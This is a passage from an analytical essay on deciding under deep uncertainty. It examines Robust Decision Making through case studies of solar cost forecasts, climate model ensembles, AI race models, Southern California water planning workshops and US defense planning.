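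An adaptive plan works only if a warning sign appears in something people monitor, early enough for them to act on it. In many AI race models, the first disaster ends the game, so a plan that changes only after a disaster changes too late. A treaty could instead be made stricter after smaller accidents, but that helps only if small accidents happen before large ones.

Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, recommend adaptable strategies as a proxy for robustness when a problem is too uncertain for realistic mathematical models. If they are right, a government can have good reason to prefer reversible measures even if it hasn't simulated any futures. It can still use an ensemble to help choose which warning signs to watch, but only for failures that the ensemble's models contain.

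### Deciding while unaware

Decision theorists call it unawareness when someone fails to consider or conceive of a state of the world, an outcome or an action relevant to the decision. Mogensen and Thorstad relate unawareness to a scale of uncertainty by Walker and colleagues (2003). At one level of the scale, people can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities. At a deeper level, they know they have little basis for such a list. At the deepest level, they are unaware of their own ignorance.

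One response is to reserve some probability for "something not on the list". In the earlier treaty example, with a 50 percent chance that the rival complies, the treaty was worth 5 and safety research 4. Suppose the government reserves 10 percent for futures it hasn't thought of. The treaty stays ahead unless it does worse than safety research by more than 9 points on average in those futures, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. If the government reserves 50 percent, a difference of just over 1 point is enough to put safety research ahead. But nobody can estimate this difference, because the futures haven't been described.

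Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that policies with satisfactory results across the known futures may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the unknown ones. This argument would partly fill the gap, but they aren't sure they would endorse it, and they find no clear evidence that researchers on deep uncertainty justify their decision rules this way.

The argument is plausible if unknown troubles cause damage in the same way as known ones. A city with a large water reserve can get through a shortage whatever caused it. The argument is much less plausible if a policy succeeds because of something all the known futures share. A treaty that limits chips might do well in every model where progress depends on chips, then fail if someone found a way to progress without them. Searching for policies with an algorithm increases this risk, because the algorithm selects policies that suit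 the futures in the ensemble.

Analysts can test the argument by leaving out one model, choosing a policy with the others and trying that policy in the omitted model. The merger example allows a small version of this test. Merging five teams into two never raises the risk when teams know nobody's skill or everybody's, but in the private-information version it raises the risk in most futures with µ between 0 and 10.

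However, the merger added little risk where it did harm, while leaving the teams alone could be far more dangerous. The argument is only that there will be some protection against catastrophe, and the merger did well by that standard. This is weak evidence because the three versions are closely related, but modelers could run the same test on any ensemble.

### The falling cost of solar power

Energy modelers have published large sets of scenarios for long enough to compare them with what happened. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) looked at 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The last column of the table compounds their annual rates over the ten years.

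| | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2020 if the cost in 2010 was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Fastest projection | Less than 6% | More than 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The actual fall was far outside the range of the projections, and running more scenarios with the same assumptions would not have helped.

Forecasts of solar's growth were also too low. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the International Energy Agency predicted growth of 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, while the actual average was 38 percent. Over a decade, growth of 38 percent a year multiplies capacity by 25, while half that rate, 19 percent, multiplies it by 5.7. Even Greenpeace, which published the most optimistic scenarios from 2007 to 2010, underestimated solar's growth.

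Way and colleagues trace much of the error to limits that modelers placed on how fast solar could spread and floors they set on its cost. Many of the models used Wright's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Cheaper solar then leads to more building, which makes solar cheaper still, and a model can project panels being installed faster than seems physically or socially possible. Modelers added the limits and floors to prevent this, but both make solar look worse. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for the floors, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below them.

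The models also left out some of what drove solar's growth. According to Creutzig, they tended to simplify climate policy, for example to a single carbon price, and so left out programs such as Germany's feed-in tariff, which supported solar directly. They also assumed that society always minimizes costs, although many households were willing to pay extra for panels on their own roofs. These omissions affected the cost projections too, because the cost of solar modules fell by about 23 percent with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, a decade of 19 percent annual growth in capacity cuts the cost by 48 percent, and a decade of 38 percent growth cuts it by 70 percent.

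Creutzig notes that modelers also often used IEA scenarios to calibrate those prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to LUT University's *Solar photovoltaics can make world fossil free faster and cheaper expected*, most of the models the IPCC relied on put the cost of solar in 2050 at more than $1,000 per kilowatt, when large plants already cost substantially less. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* points out that the IPCC's fifth assessment report, which stressed bioenergy and carbon capture, did not identify solar as a strategically important option.

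A wide spread of results does not prove that the models behind them are independent. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2021), in *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology*, compiled 1,550 scenarios whose solar capacity in 2050 differed by a factor of about 100. Much of the variation was associated with general features, such as the type of organization that produced the scenario, the energy model it used and its policy assumptions. IPCC scenarios consistently had less solar and higher costs than the others. Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine (*Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios*, 2021) that the IPCC scenarios were designed mainly around climate policies, with somewhat less focus on technology.

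Solar supports the critics, but it wasn't entirely an unknown unknown. Some people expected costs to fall quickly. Way and colleagues point to a 2010 forecast that used a simple version of Wright's law and was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the IEA or the modeling teams. The cost floor was also a parameter that anyone with access to a model could have lowered. When Creutzig and colleagues updated one model with observed costs and growth, solar supplied 30 percent of the world's electricity in 2050 with a pessimistic floor and up to 50 percent with an optimistic one. An earlier comparison of climate scenarios had put solar's share at about 5 to 17 percent.

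RDM analysts also use constraints of this kind, although a defender of RDM could fairly argue that the modeling teams were not doing RDM and that a well-run RDM study would have invited someone who believed the 2010 forecast. Robalino and Lempert's constraint rejected every combination of inputs in which a new technology spread from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. Way and colleagues put solar's average growth over three decades at 44 percent a year. A technology that started with 1 percent of a fixed market, grew at about that rate and then slowed along a standard S-shaped curve would reach half the market in about 13 years, so the ensemble had no such future. The runs therefore could not show whether including it would have changed the advice.

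The projections have improved since then. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies published from 2020 onward, with more than 150 scenarios. Large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt on average by the end of 2023, and the studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630. The range now includes much lower costs, although some studies still expect solar to cost more in 2050 than it did in 2023.

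Energy modelers have also begun to check scenarios against recent data. The *Solar PV Capacity* criterion from IAMC, an association of modelers, flags scenarios inconsistent with installed capacity and near-term market outlooks. This should catch outdated assumptions, but if solar again grows faster than the outlooks predict, the check could also flag accurate scenarios.

Way and colleagues prefer to forecast, using a version of Wright's law that also estimates its own error. In earlier tests on 50 technologies, researchers made roughly 6,000 forecasts using only the data available at each starting date, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted over periods of up to 20 years. The resulting range for solar is still wide. In a fast transition to clean energy, the 95 percent interval for solar's cost in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. But this range comes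 from a record of past errors, while an exploratory modeler's range may come from judgment alone. Analysts should use such a record where one exists, but there is no comparable record of finished AI races.

People study solar because it was such a large surprise, and the same kinds of models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. The solar case proves that thousands of runs can all miss the truth, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

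### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate models share program code as well as assumptions. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examines a new generation of models, which matched observations better than the previous one and no longer included the poorest performers. But most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. The paper concludes that the models are not independent of each other or of the previous generation, and that this largely goes unnoticed.

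A standard formula estimates how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging models. If all models have errors of the same typical size and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces the error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 24 models are equivalent to about 4.3 independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2.

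The philosopher Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asks when agreement between models is evidence that a prediction is true. One sufficient condition is that the ensemble contains at least one model adequate for the question. If all the models agree, the adequate one agrees too, so the prediction is right. To establish that an ensemble contains such a model, scientists would need to sample the whole space of plausible models, and nobody knows where that space ends. But climate ensembles mostly consist of whatever models research groups happen to have built.

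Agreement can also raise confidence in a prediction without proving it, if the models are more likely to agree on the prediction when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a scientist starts at 50 percent confidence, and the models have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on the prediction if it is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. Agreement then raises the scientist's confidence to 75 percent. If common code raises the chance of agreement on a false prediction to 80 percent, confidence rises only to 53 percent. Parker considers several arguments of this kind, including one that treats the models as jurors who are each more likely to be right than wrong. Scientists could not show that the necessary conditions held for the climate models of the time, a result Parker calls disappointing.

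Parker's conclusion about agreement among climate models does not affect other reasons for trusting them. Physicists have strong independent evidence that greenhouse gases trap heat, and modelers can check the models against past warming. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the problem is relying on agreement, not the models themselves, and that agreement can still be informative when only one of the hypotheses can be true. It is less reliable for choosing between overlapping ranges, such as warming of 2 to 4 degrees and warming of 1.5 to 3.5 degrees, because both can be right.

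Evidence for a climate model's physics can justify trust in predictions that nobody can check yet, but there is no comparable evidence for the payoffs or disaster rates in an AI race model. When race models agree, that agreement has to provide most of the support for their conclusion, so it matters more than it does for climate models that they are independent of each other.

Defenders reply that analysts can make an ensemble more diverse or correct for its lack of diversity. They can ask groups that disagree to build models separately, or look for the plausible models whose results differ most. Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte recommend including a wider variety of models and methods in IPCC assessments. Analysts can also give less weight to models that are nearly copies of others, and Knutti and colleagues show that statistical methods can detect similarities between versions of a model.

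Weighting models, like reweighting futures, can't supply a result that none of them produced. Every one of the 2,905 solar projections was below 6 percent a year, so no weighted average of them could have reached 15 percent. A deliberately diverse ensemble could have reached it if someone had included a model without cost floors. But to diversify an ensemble on purpose, designers need some idea of which assumption might be wrong.

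### What early race models left out

AI race models also share origins. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues built on the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh group the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues together because the firms in both make decisions they can't later revise. In both models, more competitors usually mean more danger. This may be partly because neither model lets a team slow down after seeing what its rivals do.

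In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. An analyst could vary every input of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues and never find a team that pauses, watches its rivals and then resumes. But since the 1980s, economists had studied research races in which firms respond to each other's progress, and in a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, waiting to use a risky technology allows more learning. An ensemble made only of one-shot models would therefore have left out repeated decisions to pause, while one that drew on the wider literature might have included something similar. This comparison doesn't show that nobody had thought of pausing or that the early models gave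 bad advice, and the calls to slow down don't show that companies will do so.

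## Experiments on how decision-makers use the results

Adding models and futures makes an ensemble less likely to miss something, but it also gives decision-makers more results to read, and critics say that thousands of futures overwhelm them. Researchers have studied how water managers, experts and participants in experiments use such results, but they did not all measure the same outcome. An analysis can improve people's understanding of a problem, raise their confidence, make them willing to change a plan, or lead them to a better decision. None of these guarantees the others. For instance, an impressive presentation can make a manager more confident in a bad plan.

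### Workshops with water managers

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California when RAND began working with it. Its 2005 plan called for 75 percent more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025, but did not account for climate change. RAND researchers examined the plan in four workshops with the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. Groves, Knopman and colleagues (2008) documented the workshops in *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* so that RAND could refine its approach.

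Participants answered surveys throughout the workshops, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) presents some of the results. The first three workshops compared a few conventional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and RDM with scenario discovery. The table shows how participants rated two of these approaches.

| Statement | Conventional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
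|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Participants found scenario discovery more useful for planning but much harder to explain, which partly supports the critics. This difficulty also weakens the argument that exploratory modeling opens assumptions to public challenge, because an official who can't explain an analysis has to ask voters to trust the analysts.

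The probabilistic forecasts did worse, according to *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015), a set of case studies based on interviews with water agencies. The forecasts gave only a 7 percent chance of a shortage if the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals. This result is easy to understand, but the managers didn't believe the underlying probabilities and rejected the approach early on.

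The fourth workshop, which Knopman, Lempert and colleagues (2008) describe in *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire*, presented an RDM analysis of adaptive plans. Afterwards, 35 percent of participants thought the consequences of a bad change in climate were more serious than they had believed, and 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, but 75 percent thought the agency's planners were better able to manage the effects. Lempert also reports more support for early investment in saving water. The slides don't include the number of participants.

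These figures measure confidence and willingness to change a plan. Participants compared their views before and after the same workshop, so any change could have come from the analysis, from spending a day discussing the problem with colleagues and RAND staff, or both. Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, told Raucher and Raucher that it was unclear whether support for the plan grew because of the results or because a respected organization had led the process.

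It is also unclear what the agency changed as a result. Lempert says the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the agency chose to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. Raucher and Raucher say the managers used the RDM results to expand and speed up investment in recycled water and desalinated groundwater, but later say the additional analysis did not affect the managers' final decision. The surveys are therefore better evidence that participants were willing to change the plan than that RDM led the agency to change it.

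Atwater's account also more directly supports the claim that the results overload decision-makers. Managers found the histograms and scatter plots hard to interpret and needed a consultant to explain them. Partly for that reason, IEUA chose conventional scenarios for its later planning, though its long-term resource plan, the *2015 IRP*, includes a RAND memo on climate resilience as an appendix.

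### Two experimental studies

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on how people judge the output of scenario discovery. Normally, the algorithm sets separate limits on each input. Analysts can also "rotate" the inputs, so that a single limit applies to a combination of them. This can make the description of a policy's failures simpler and more accurate. Participants preferred descriptions based on rotated inputs, but mainly when the combined inputs were conceptually similar.

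The merger example shows why similarity might matter. Merging five teams into two raises the risk when µ, the importance of skill, is greater than about 0.3 plus seven times the enmity between teams. This limit has a density and a coverage above 99 percent, compared with 90 and 85 percent for the box "µ above 5". But few ministers would know what a combination of skill's importance and enmity meant, so the more accurate summary can be less useful.

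Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios written by people and scenarios derived from simulations. The experts found the written ones easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the simulated ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between them. This matches the ratings in the California workshops, but in both cases people judged how useful the results seemed, which doesn't show that they made better choices.

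Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, came closer to measuring choices. They asked participants to recommend a way to manage a fishery under severe uncertainty while meeting several objectives. Participants could explore a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the future as scenarios to some and as forecasts to others. The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions describes the forecasts as best-estimate probabilities and says participants learn that scientists disagree about how large a catch is sustainable.

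Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants who saw scenarios significantly more often chose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainties, apparently largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The result is encouraging for RDM, but it shows better decisions only if robustness is the right standard. In the earlier treaty example, someone who focuses on the worst case will choose safety research, which is worth the same whatever the rival does. Someone who thinks the rival is as likely to comply as to cheat will choose the treaty. The first person would score higher in an experiment that counts robust choices, though Broome would favor the second.

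The researchers originally planned to leave the most successful adaptive strategy off the list of options and measure how often participants found it themselves. That would have tested the claim that scenarios help people design better policies. The published finding is about which strategies people chose, and the two groups did not differ much in how they explored. Both groups also had a decision tool, so the experiment can't show whether either did better than people without one.

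The table shows which of the four outcomes the main findings of each study address.

| Study | Understanding | Confidence | Willingness to change a plan | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workshops | Ratings of how easy results are to explain | Views of the agency's ability to cope | Support for early investment | None |
| Parker and colleagues | Experts' views and users' preferences | None | None | None |
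| Gong and colleagues | None | None | None | Whether people chose robust strategies |

### Summarizing thousands of runs

Decision-makers mostly see a summary of the thousands of futures, usually a few conditions under which a policy fails or a chart of the trade-offs between policies. The summary is more likely to prevent overload if the failures have a few common causes, and this matters more than the number of runs.

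The US Bureau of Reclamation used 23,508 simulated futures in a study of the Colorado River, but Raucher and Raucher describe one of the main dangers with just two conditions: the river's long-term average flow falls by more than 8 percent, and its flow in the driest eight years is below about 11 million acre-feet a year. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California ran many thousands of cases. Some of its decision-makers worried that the method was too complex to be useful, but it gave them practical warning signs to monitor.

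At the Inland Empire agency, by contrast, an expanded analysis of more than 2,000 combinations did not narrow the threats to a small set, and managers did not find the long list particularly useful. Raucher and Raucher say these combinations varied the agency's own actions as well as outside conditions. This may partly explain why the list was long, since different plans can fail for different reasons.

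A short summary, when one is possible, can make an important assumption much easier to see. Lempert and colleagues describe a RAND study of whether renewing a US program that backs terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. The model had 17 uncertain inputs, and analysts ran it thousands of times. The two inputs that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay for after such an attack. RAND charted these two inputs and shaded the region where the program saved money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the program would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured. The chart showed that almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion.

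A summary also leaves things out, and the person who writes it decides what they are. RAND's analysis of the Inland Empire plan involved several such decisions:

- **What counts as a failure.** The agency set the limit at 20 percent above the plan's expected cost, or $3.75 billion. The plan exceeded this in 120 of 200 futures. A different limit would change the count and perhaps the conditions that explain it.
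- **How to price a shortage.** Analysts assumed that water bought during a drought would cost about 2.5 times as much as imported water cost at the time. This affects the total cost of every future with a shortage.
- **How many failures to explain.** Analysts reduced six uncertain inputs to three conditions: a large fall in precipitation, large effects of climate change on imported water, and less rain reaching the aquifers.
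- **How to compare the plans.** A chart by Lempert and colleagues showed the number of costly futures under the 2005 plan and six alternatives. It listed the plans by how hard they would be to carry out, because better cost data weren't available. Managers could see that one plan left fewer costly futures than another, but not how much the extra protection would cost.

The third choice had the largest effect on the story. Lempert and colleagues write that the plan "should fare reasonably well" unless all three conditions occur together. But according to Lempert's slides, the three factors explain 70 percent of the costly futures. If that means 84 of the 120 costly futures met all three conditions, 36 did not. At most 116 of the 200 futures were outside the conditions, so the plan was too expensive in at least 31 percent of those. A manager who remembered only the three conditions would think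 the plan was much safer than it was in the runs.

A single percentage can mislead even when it is correct. Raucher and Raucher report that the two conditions described above lead to a failure 87 percent of the time for the Colorado River, and that a similar pair of conditions contains 86 percent of the failures for the level of Lake Mead. The numbers look alike, but the first is a density and the second is a coverage. A manager can't work out from the density how many failures happen under other conditions, or from the coverage how often the conditions lead to a failure.

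The analyst also decides which futures to run before summarizing any of them. According to RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), precipitation declines in all 200 futures, although climate projections also allowed winter precipitation to rise by about 10 percent. This was a sensible way to look for failures, because the plan did well in wetter conditions. But Lempert and colleagues (2013) call the 200 cases a "statistically representative sample" and don't mention the restriction, so readers could easily conclude that the plan fails in 60 percent of all plausible futures.

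Some participants may have drawn a similar conclusion. After the workshop that presented this analysis, 40 percent thought bad outcomes were more likely than they had previously believed. They may have had good reasons, such as what they had learned about the climate projections. But a set of futures chosen to be dry is not evidence that a dry future is likely. If the count influenced them, RDM changed their beliefs about probabilities even though analysts had not used the count to estimate a probability.

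Interactive tools give users some control over selection by letting them move the limit for failure or look at runs a summary leaves out, but designers still decide what users can change. The fishery project's tool, for example, was meant to place "reasonable constraints" on the options and their possible performance. Managers who need a consultant to read a scatter plot may also need one to use the tool. An easier safeguard is to report density and coverage together and describe a few of the failures outside the box. Two teams could also summarize the same runs separately to show how much the summary depends on who writes it.

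A short list of conditions is also more useful if people can observe them. A water manager can measure precipitation, but nobody can measure µ or enmity directly. An equally short summary of an AI race model might therefore be easy to read but give a minister little to act on.

### Evidence of better results

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the studies by Parker and Gong record how people use and perceive RDM tools today, not the long-run results of their decisions. RDM's developers wrote in 2006 that the claim that it improves decisions "must be empirically tested". Defenders could instead cite the failures of traditional methods under deep uncertainty, but Mogensen and Thorstad reply that those failures don't favor RDM over other alternatives, including ones nobody has developed yet.

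Newer research has focused more on the algorithms than on the people who use their output. *Simulation-Based Generation and Analysis of Multidimensional Future Scenarios with Time Series Clustering*, a 2024 conference paper, notes that little work exists on evaluating scenarios after a simulation generates them. It offers visual and statistical methods for doing so. These methods can improve a summary of the scenarios, but they can't show whether a manager who reads it will make better decisions.

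Experimenters could avoid waiting decades by running a simulated fishery to the end and scoring each participant's policy by the result. But they would first have to choose how many fish the simulated sea could sustain. If they gave every number in the range participants had explored the same chance of being picked, they would be assuming the equal weights that critics dispute. They could instead base the simulation on a real fishery whose history participants didn't know, so that past events determined the score.

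Real agencies can provide some evidence too. The Inland Empire plan set targets for 2025, so an evaluator could now compare the agency's costs and shortages with RAND's simulations. But that comparison would cover only one future, and we can't observe what would have happened without the workshops. To estimate the effect of RDM, researchers would have to follow many similar agencies for years, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to use it.

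## The record in defense planning

The US Department of Defense began paying for analysis across many scenarios about 25 years before the water workshops in California. It has since commissioned many more studies and written some of their ideas into official procedures. There is much less evidence that the methods changed what it bought or how it organized its forces.

### War games and many scenarios

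In 1979, the Defense Department asked for a way to combine war gaming with computer models. Much American analysis at the time treated nuclear war as a single all-or-nothing exchange, and the department wanted to study longer wars that could take different courses. Work on the RAND Strategy Assessment Center began in April 1980, funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency.

A war game lets players react to each other, but each game follows only one course and is slow to repeat. The center replaced the players with sets of rules, called agents. Blue Agent made decisions for the United States and Red Agent for the Soviet Union. Scenario Agent decided what other countries would do, such as whether to let a superpower use their airspace, and Force Agent worked out the results of battles. The agents could make mistakes, such as Blue attacking because its intelligence was out of date. People could also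 take over from the agents.

Analysts could then change an assumption and run the whole war again. They planned to vary the superpowers' strategies and behavior as well as the outcomes of battles, but they could vary Soviet behavior only in ways that someone had written rules for.

Paul Davis, who co-wrote an early assessment of the center, later turned this work into a general method called exploratory analysis. In a history of the subject for RAND (2012), he treats the term as more or less interchangeable with Bankes's "exploratory modeling". In Davis's view, "war with North Korea" only names a scenario. To run a model, an analyst also has to specify each side's aims and strategy, the warning time, the size of the forces, how well their weapons work and the weather, and choose the model's structure. Exploratory analysis varies all of these at once.

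Exploration quickly becomes unmanageable with hundreds of inputs, so Davis recommends building models in layers. The top layer has perhaps 3 to 12 broad variables, and the layers below explain what would make each of them high or low. Large organizations also need standard cases that everyone can use. Davis suggests exploring widely first, then picking a few test cases such that forces able to handle all of them could probably handle any other case. The three cases from a study of long-range conventional strikes tested how fast the United States could respond, whether it could find mobile targets, and whether it could destroy deeply buried ones. Three cases are much easier to use than thousands of runs, but anyone who sees only those three has to trust the exploration used to choose them.

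In *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis*, Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997) showed the Air Force what exploration could add. They used an optimizing model to find the mix of weapons that would finish a campaign in Southwest Asia soonest. With the best estimate of every input, the campaign took 22 days and used 15,502 of one weapon, 6,960 of another and 5,003 of a third. But small changes to the weapons' reliability, the sortie rate or the deployment schedule made the recommended mix change erratically.

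After much broader runs, Brooks and colleagues concluded that the problem was how they had used the model. Many analysts would have blamed the model itself or the data and paid for repairs, but neither was at fault. An optimizer reports a single best mix even if many others do nearly as well, so a small change in an input can shift its answer greatly. A buyer who saw only the first run would have had no reason to doubt the figure of 15,502. Exploration maps the range of mixes that meet the campaign's objectives, so officials can choose among them by cost or risk.

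The Air Force sponsored this work, but it was only a demonstration. Brooks and colleagues used a model and data they already had, assumed good weather and no losses, and said they were not recommending any purchase.

### Capabilities-based planning

Some of these ideas became official policy in the Pentagon's 2001 defense review, which introduced capabilities-based planning. Planners had judged the size of US forces largely by whether they could fight two major regional wars. The Hart-Rudman Commission criticized this standard for failing to produce the capabilities needed for more varied crises. In capabilities-based planning, planners ask which capabilities would cope with a wide range of challenges and circumstances, and which of them the country can afford.

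Davis illustrates the idea with a chart of possible wars that vary in warning time and enemy strength. In the mid-to-late 1990s, US forces could not have dealt effectively with wars that began with little warning. A fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would have made success possible in many of these wars, if circumstances such as help from allies were favorable. Davis would judge this force by how many more situations it could handle, rather than by how much it improved the result in the standard case.

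The chart is a good way to find a weakness that does not appear in the standard case. But a score based on the share of the chart in which a force succeeds depends on where the chart ends, just as a share of futures depends on the range chosen.

According to Davis, the Pentagon's use of capabilities-based planning had major effects but took some "unfortunate twists" early on. Officials refused to discuss scenarios about specific adversaries, and often didn't make the choices needed to keep plans within the budget. It is hard to test whether a plan would fail without specific adversaries, and planners can avoid trade-offs if they have no budget limit. Davis thinks practice later improved.

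The services wrote their own versions of the procedure. *The United States Air Force Approach to Capabilities-Based Planning & Programming (CBP&P)* (Jones and Herslow, 2005) quotes a call for a mix of capabilities "consistent with pre-defined operational concepts". Exploratory analysis would vary those concepts too, because a force that suits one way of fighting may not suit another.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the next defense review, from 2006. It reported in 2007 that senior officials had been closely involved throughout, but that the department had not comprehensively assessed different ways to organize and size its forces. Capabilities-based planning, which the department had adopted five years before the review, requires such a comparison of options.

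Davis's RAND history credits the methods with some larger changes. It reports that RAND's work on planning for shocks contributed significantly to the strategy in the defense review of the late 1990s. It also says the Pentagon now accepts portfolio analysis, in which planners balance investments across several objectives, and cites Defense Secretary Robert Gates's 2009 call to "rebalance" US forces, which had focused on traditional wars. But Gates was writing during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which could have led him to the same conclusion without portfolio analysis.

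The clearest change in practice that Davis describes is in logistics. RAND's Velocity Management project had major effects on how the US Army supplies its units, and later work helped the Army sustain its forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Davis explains that the newer logistics work dealt less with deep uncertainty than with quickly analyzing plentiful data on what units were using. This work shows that the military will adopt RAND's advice, but it is poor evidence for exploratory modeling.

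### The munitions study

*Estimating Conventional Munitions Requirements* (Kassing, Crawford and colleagues, 1991) suggested that planners should address uncertainties they were largely ignoring when they decided how many munitions the military needed. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to part of this problem by asking which mix of air-launched weapons would serve the United States well across a wide range of future threats and budgets.

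Lempert and his colleagues built a fast model that assigns weapons to targets and placed it inside a "scenario generator", which produced many thousands of possible futures, each a series of military campaigns over 20 years. They compared strategies for stocking munitions. They began with a broad range of strategies, designed others that might be more robust, and stress-tested these. They examined one strategy, which they called "Big+Deter-Mixed", more closely in a moderate scenario and an extreme one.

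The analysis identified a robust strategy, but its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rule for replacing them after each campaign.

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose the Air Force has 1,000 missiles and 1,000 bombs that cost the same, and uses 800 missiles and 100 bombs in a war. It can afford 500 replacements before the next one. If it replaces weapons in proportion to their use, it will have about 644 missiles and 956 bombs. If it splits the money equally, it will have 450 missiles and 1,150 bombs. If a second war needs 600 missiles, the Air Force will have enough under the first rule but will be 150 short under the second, even though it started with the same mix in both cases.

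Lempert and colleagues found this because they chose a model in which one war follows another. Brooks and colleagues' 1997 model covered a single campaign, so they could not have found it however many runs they made.

RAND describes the munitions study as a "proof-of-concept demonstration", and there is no public sign that it changed a purchase. The study also suggested how RDM might fit into the Pentagon's planning process, and RAND researchers were still making similar proposals years later. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019) recommended methods for deep uncertainty, particularly RDM, to a new Air Force planning organization. Popper (2022) wrote *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency. These repeated proposals suggest that RDM had not become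 routine in defense planning.

Wars seem to have drawn more attention to munitions than studies have. Tirpak (2025), in *Sustained Munitions Production and Lower-Cost Designs*, calls munitions a longtime "bill-payer" in the Air Force budget, meaning the service cut them in peacetime to fund more pressing needs. The Air Force grew alarmed after more than two years of war in Ukraine and the Middle East. In 2026, writers on defense acquisition were still arguing that more production would not be enough unless the military also changed how it generates demand for weapons.

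### GAO's review of the Pentagon's analysis

During the 1990s, each service analyzed its needs with its own assumptions, which tended to favor the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld therefore had no objective way to decide whether to buy more ships or more fighter aircraft. In 2002, the Defense Department set up a procedure called Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA). Three central offices would write a common starting point for each threat, and the services would use it to explore different forces and ways of fighting.

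GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that SSA had not given senior leaders the analysis they needed. The table shows what happened to the three documents that made up each starting point.

| Document | Office responsible | Contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Planning Scenario | Policy office | The threat, the strategy and the main assumptions | Service officials said many were out of date in 2018 |
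| Concept of operations | Joint Staff | How US forces would fight, and with which major units | The Joint Staff stopped writing them in 2015 and retired the old ones in 2018 |
| Detailed View | Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | The numbers and types of units needed | One took one to two years, and the office gave up on them in 2012 |

The services went on using the old scenarios and concepts. Some adapted them to newer intelligence, after which their results were no longer comparable.

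The four services also did little to test their assumptions. They all tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for a war, even though they were reporting readiness problems that would take four years or more to fix. They could have begun to question this assumption with a single run using less-ready forces, without needing thousands.

GAO concluded that SSA had not led to any significant change in forces or spending. The Pentagon's leaders had said much the same in a 2016 memorandum, attributing the large shifts in resources since the Cold War to wars and budget cuts.

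The Air Force provided at least one useful exception. For its 2019 budget request, it examined how risk would change with different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different investments in munitions and base defense. It found that it could reduce risk by keeping F-35 purchases steady, instead of increasing them, and spending the savings on munitions. GAO cites this as an example of analysis that services did when their leaders told them to, but does not report whether the Air Force acted on the finding.

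SSA's troubles are evidence of how a large bureaucracy responds when it is invited to vary its assumptions. They don't suggest that RDM gives bad advice, because SSA was not RDM.

The department accepted GAO's three recommendations, but it attributed SSA's problems to poor implementation rather than a flawed design. It also said the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. In April 2021, it created an Analysis Working Group to guide its analytic work. A February 2022 memorandum set standards for analysis that supports strategic decisions. Analysts must give leaders several options and point out the main assumptions. A joint study should include at least one case built on the common starting point, but the department also expects cases that depart from it.

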